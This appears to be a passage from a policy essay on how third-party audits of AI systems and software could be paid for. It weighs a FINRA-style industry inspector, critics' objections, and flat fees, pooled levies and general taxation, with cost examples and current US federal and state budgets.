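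FINRA solves part of the payment problem. Its members pay for it, but a broker that dislikes an inspection can't take its fees to a more lenient inspector. A FINRA for AI could also share tests and incident reports between developers, as the nuclear industry's safety body does. But its members would still have a common interest in weak rules, and they could press together for less checking even with only one inspector.

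Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI has no equivalent body of law or agency. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under the commission's supervision. They would prefer a new expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing, competition and data protection.

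David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has the opposite worry. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him calling the proposal a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to wait for approval while China catches up, and large companies to use the rules against smaller ones. His objection applies mainly to tests before release. Inspecting models already in use, or re-testing other auditors' work, would cause much less delay.

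### Three ways to pay

The firm that pays for a check doesn't have to choose the checker. A regulator could assign an auditor to a payroll vendor, set the fee in advance and send the vendor the bill. The vendor's prices would then reflect the cost of checking its product. The fee has to cover a thorough audit, because otherwise the auditor can profit only by doing less.

Charging a flat fee per audit is hard on small firms. Suppose an audit costs $100,000, and an industry has one vendor with $1 million in annual revenue and another with $99 million. The fee would take 10% of the small vendor's revenue and about 0.1% of the large one's. A levy of 0.2% of revenue would raise the same $200,000 for both audits, but the small vendor would pay $2,000 and the large one $198,000. However, the levy charges careful and careless vendors at the same rate. Firms also wouldn't pay the full cost of auditing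 a small product, so they may sell products that aren't worth the cost of checking.

A pooled levy suits tools and tests that the whole industry can use. In the earlier example of ten vendors that share an AI model, a levy of $6,000 on each would pay for all five worthwhile rounds of testing. If the levy is compulsory, nobody can free-ride. The levy could also pay for re-tests of auditors, which no vendor has any reason to buy.

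The people who run the pool need protection from those who pay into it. If developers can threaten to cut the budget after a critical report, a central pool has the same weakness as a private fee. Fixing the contribution rate in law for several years would make that threat harder to carry out.

General taxation makes more sense when the benefits reach well beyond the industry. Checks on curl help almost everyone who owns a phone, and it would be hard to identify and bill every company that uses it. Taxes can also fund research into dangers that developers would prefer not to have studied. But taxpayers would cover costs that the firms create, and the research and checks would have to compete with other public services for funding each year.

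The sums so far are small. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of up to $10 million, about what the FDA collects in fees for two new drug applications. States are beginning to charge the industry instead. Illinois will require large developers to pay fees when they file their disclosure statements. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have let California charge verifiers for their supervision, but the final digest leaves this out, so taxpayers may have to cover the cost.
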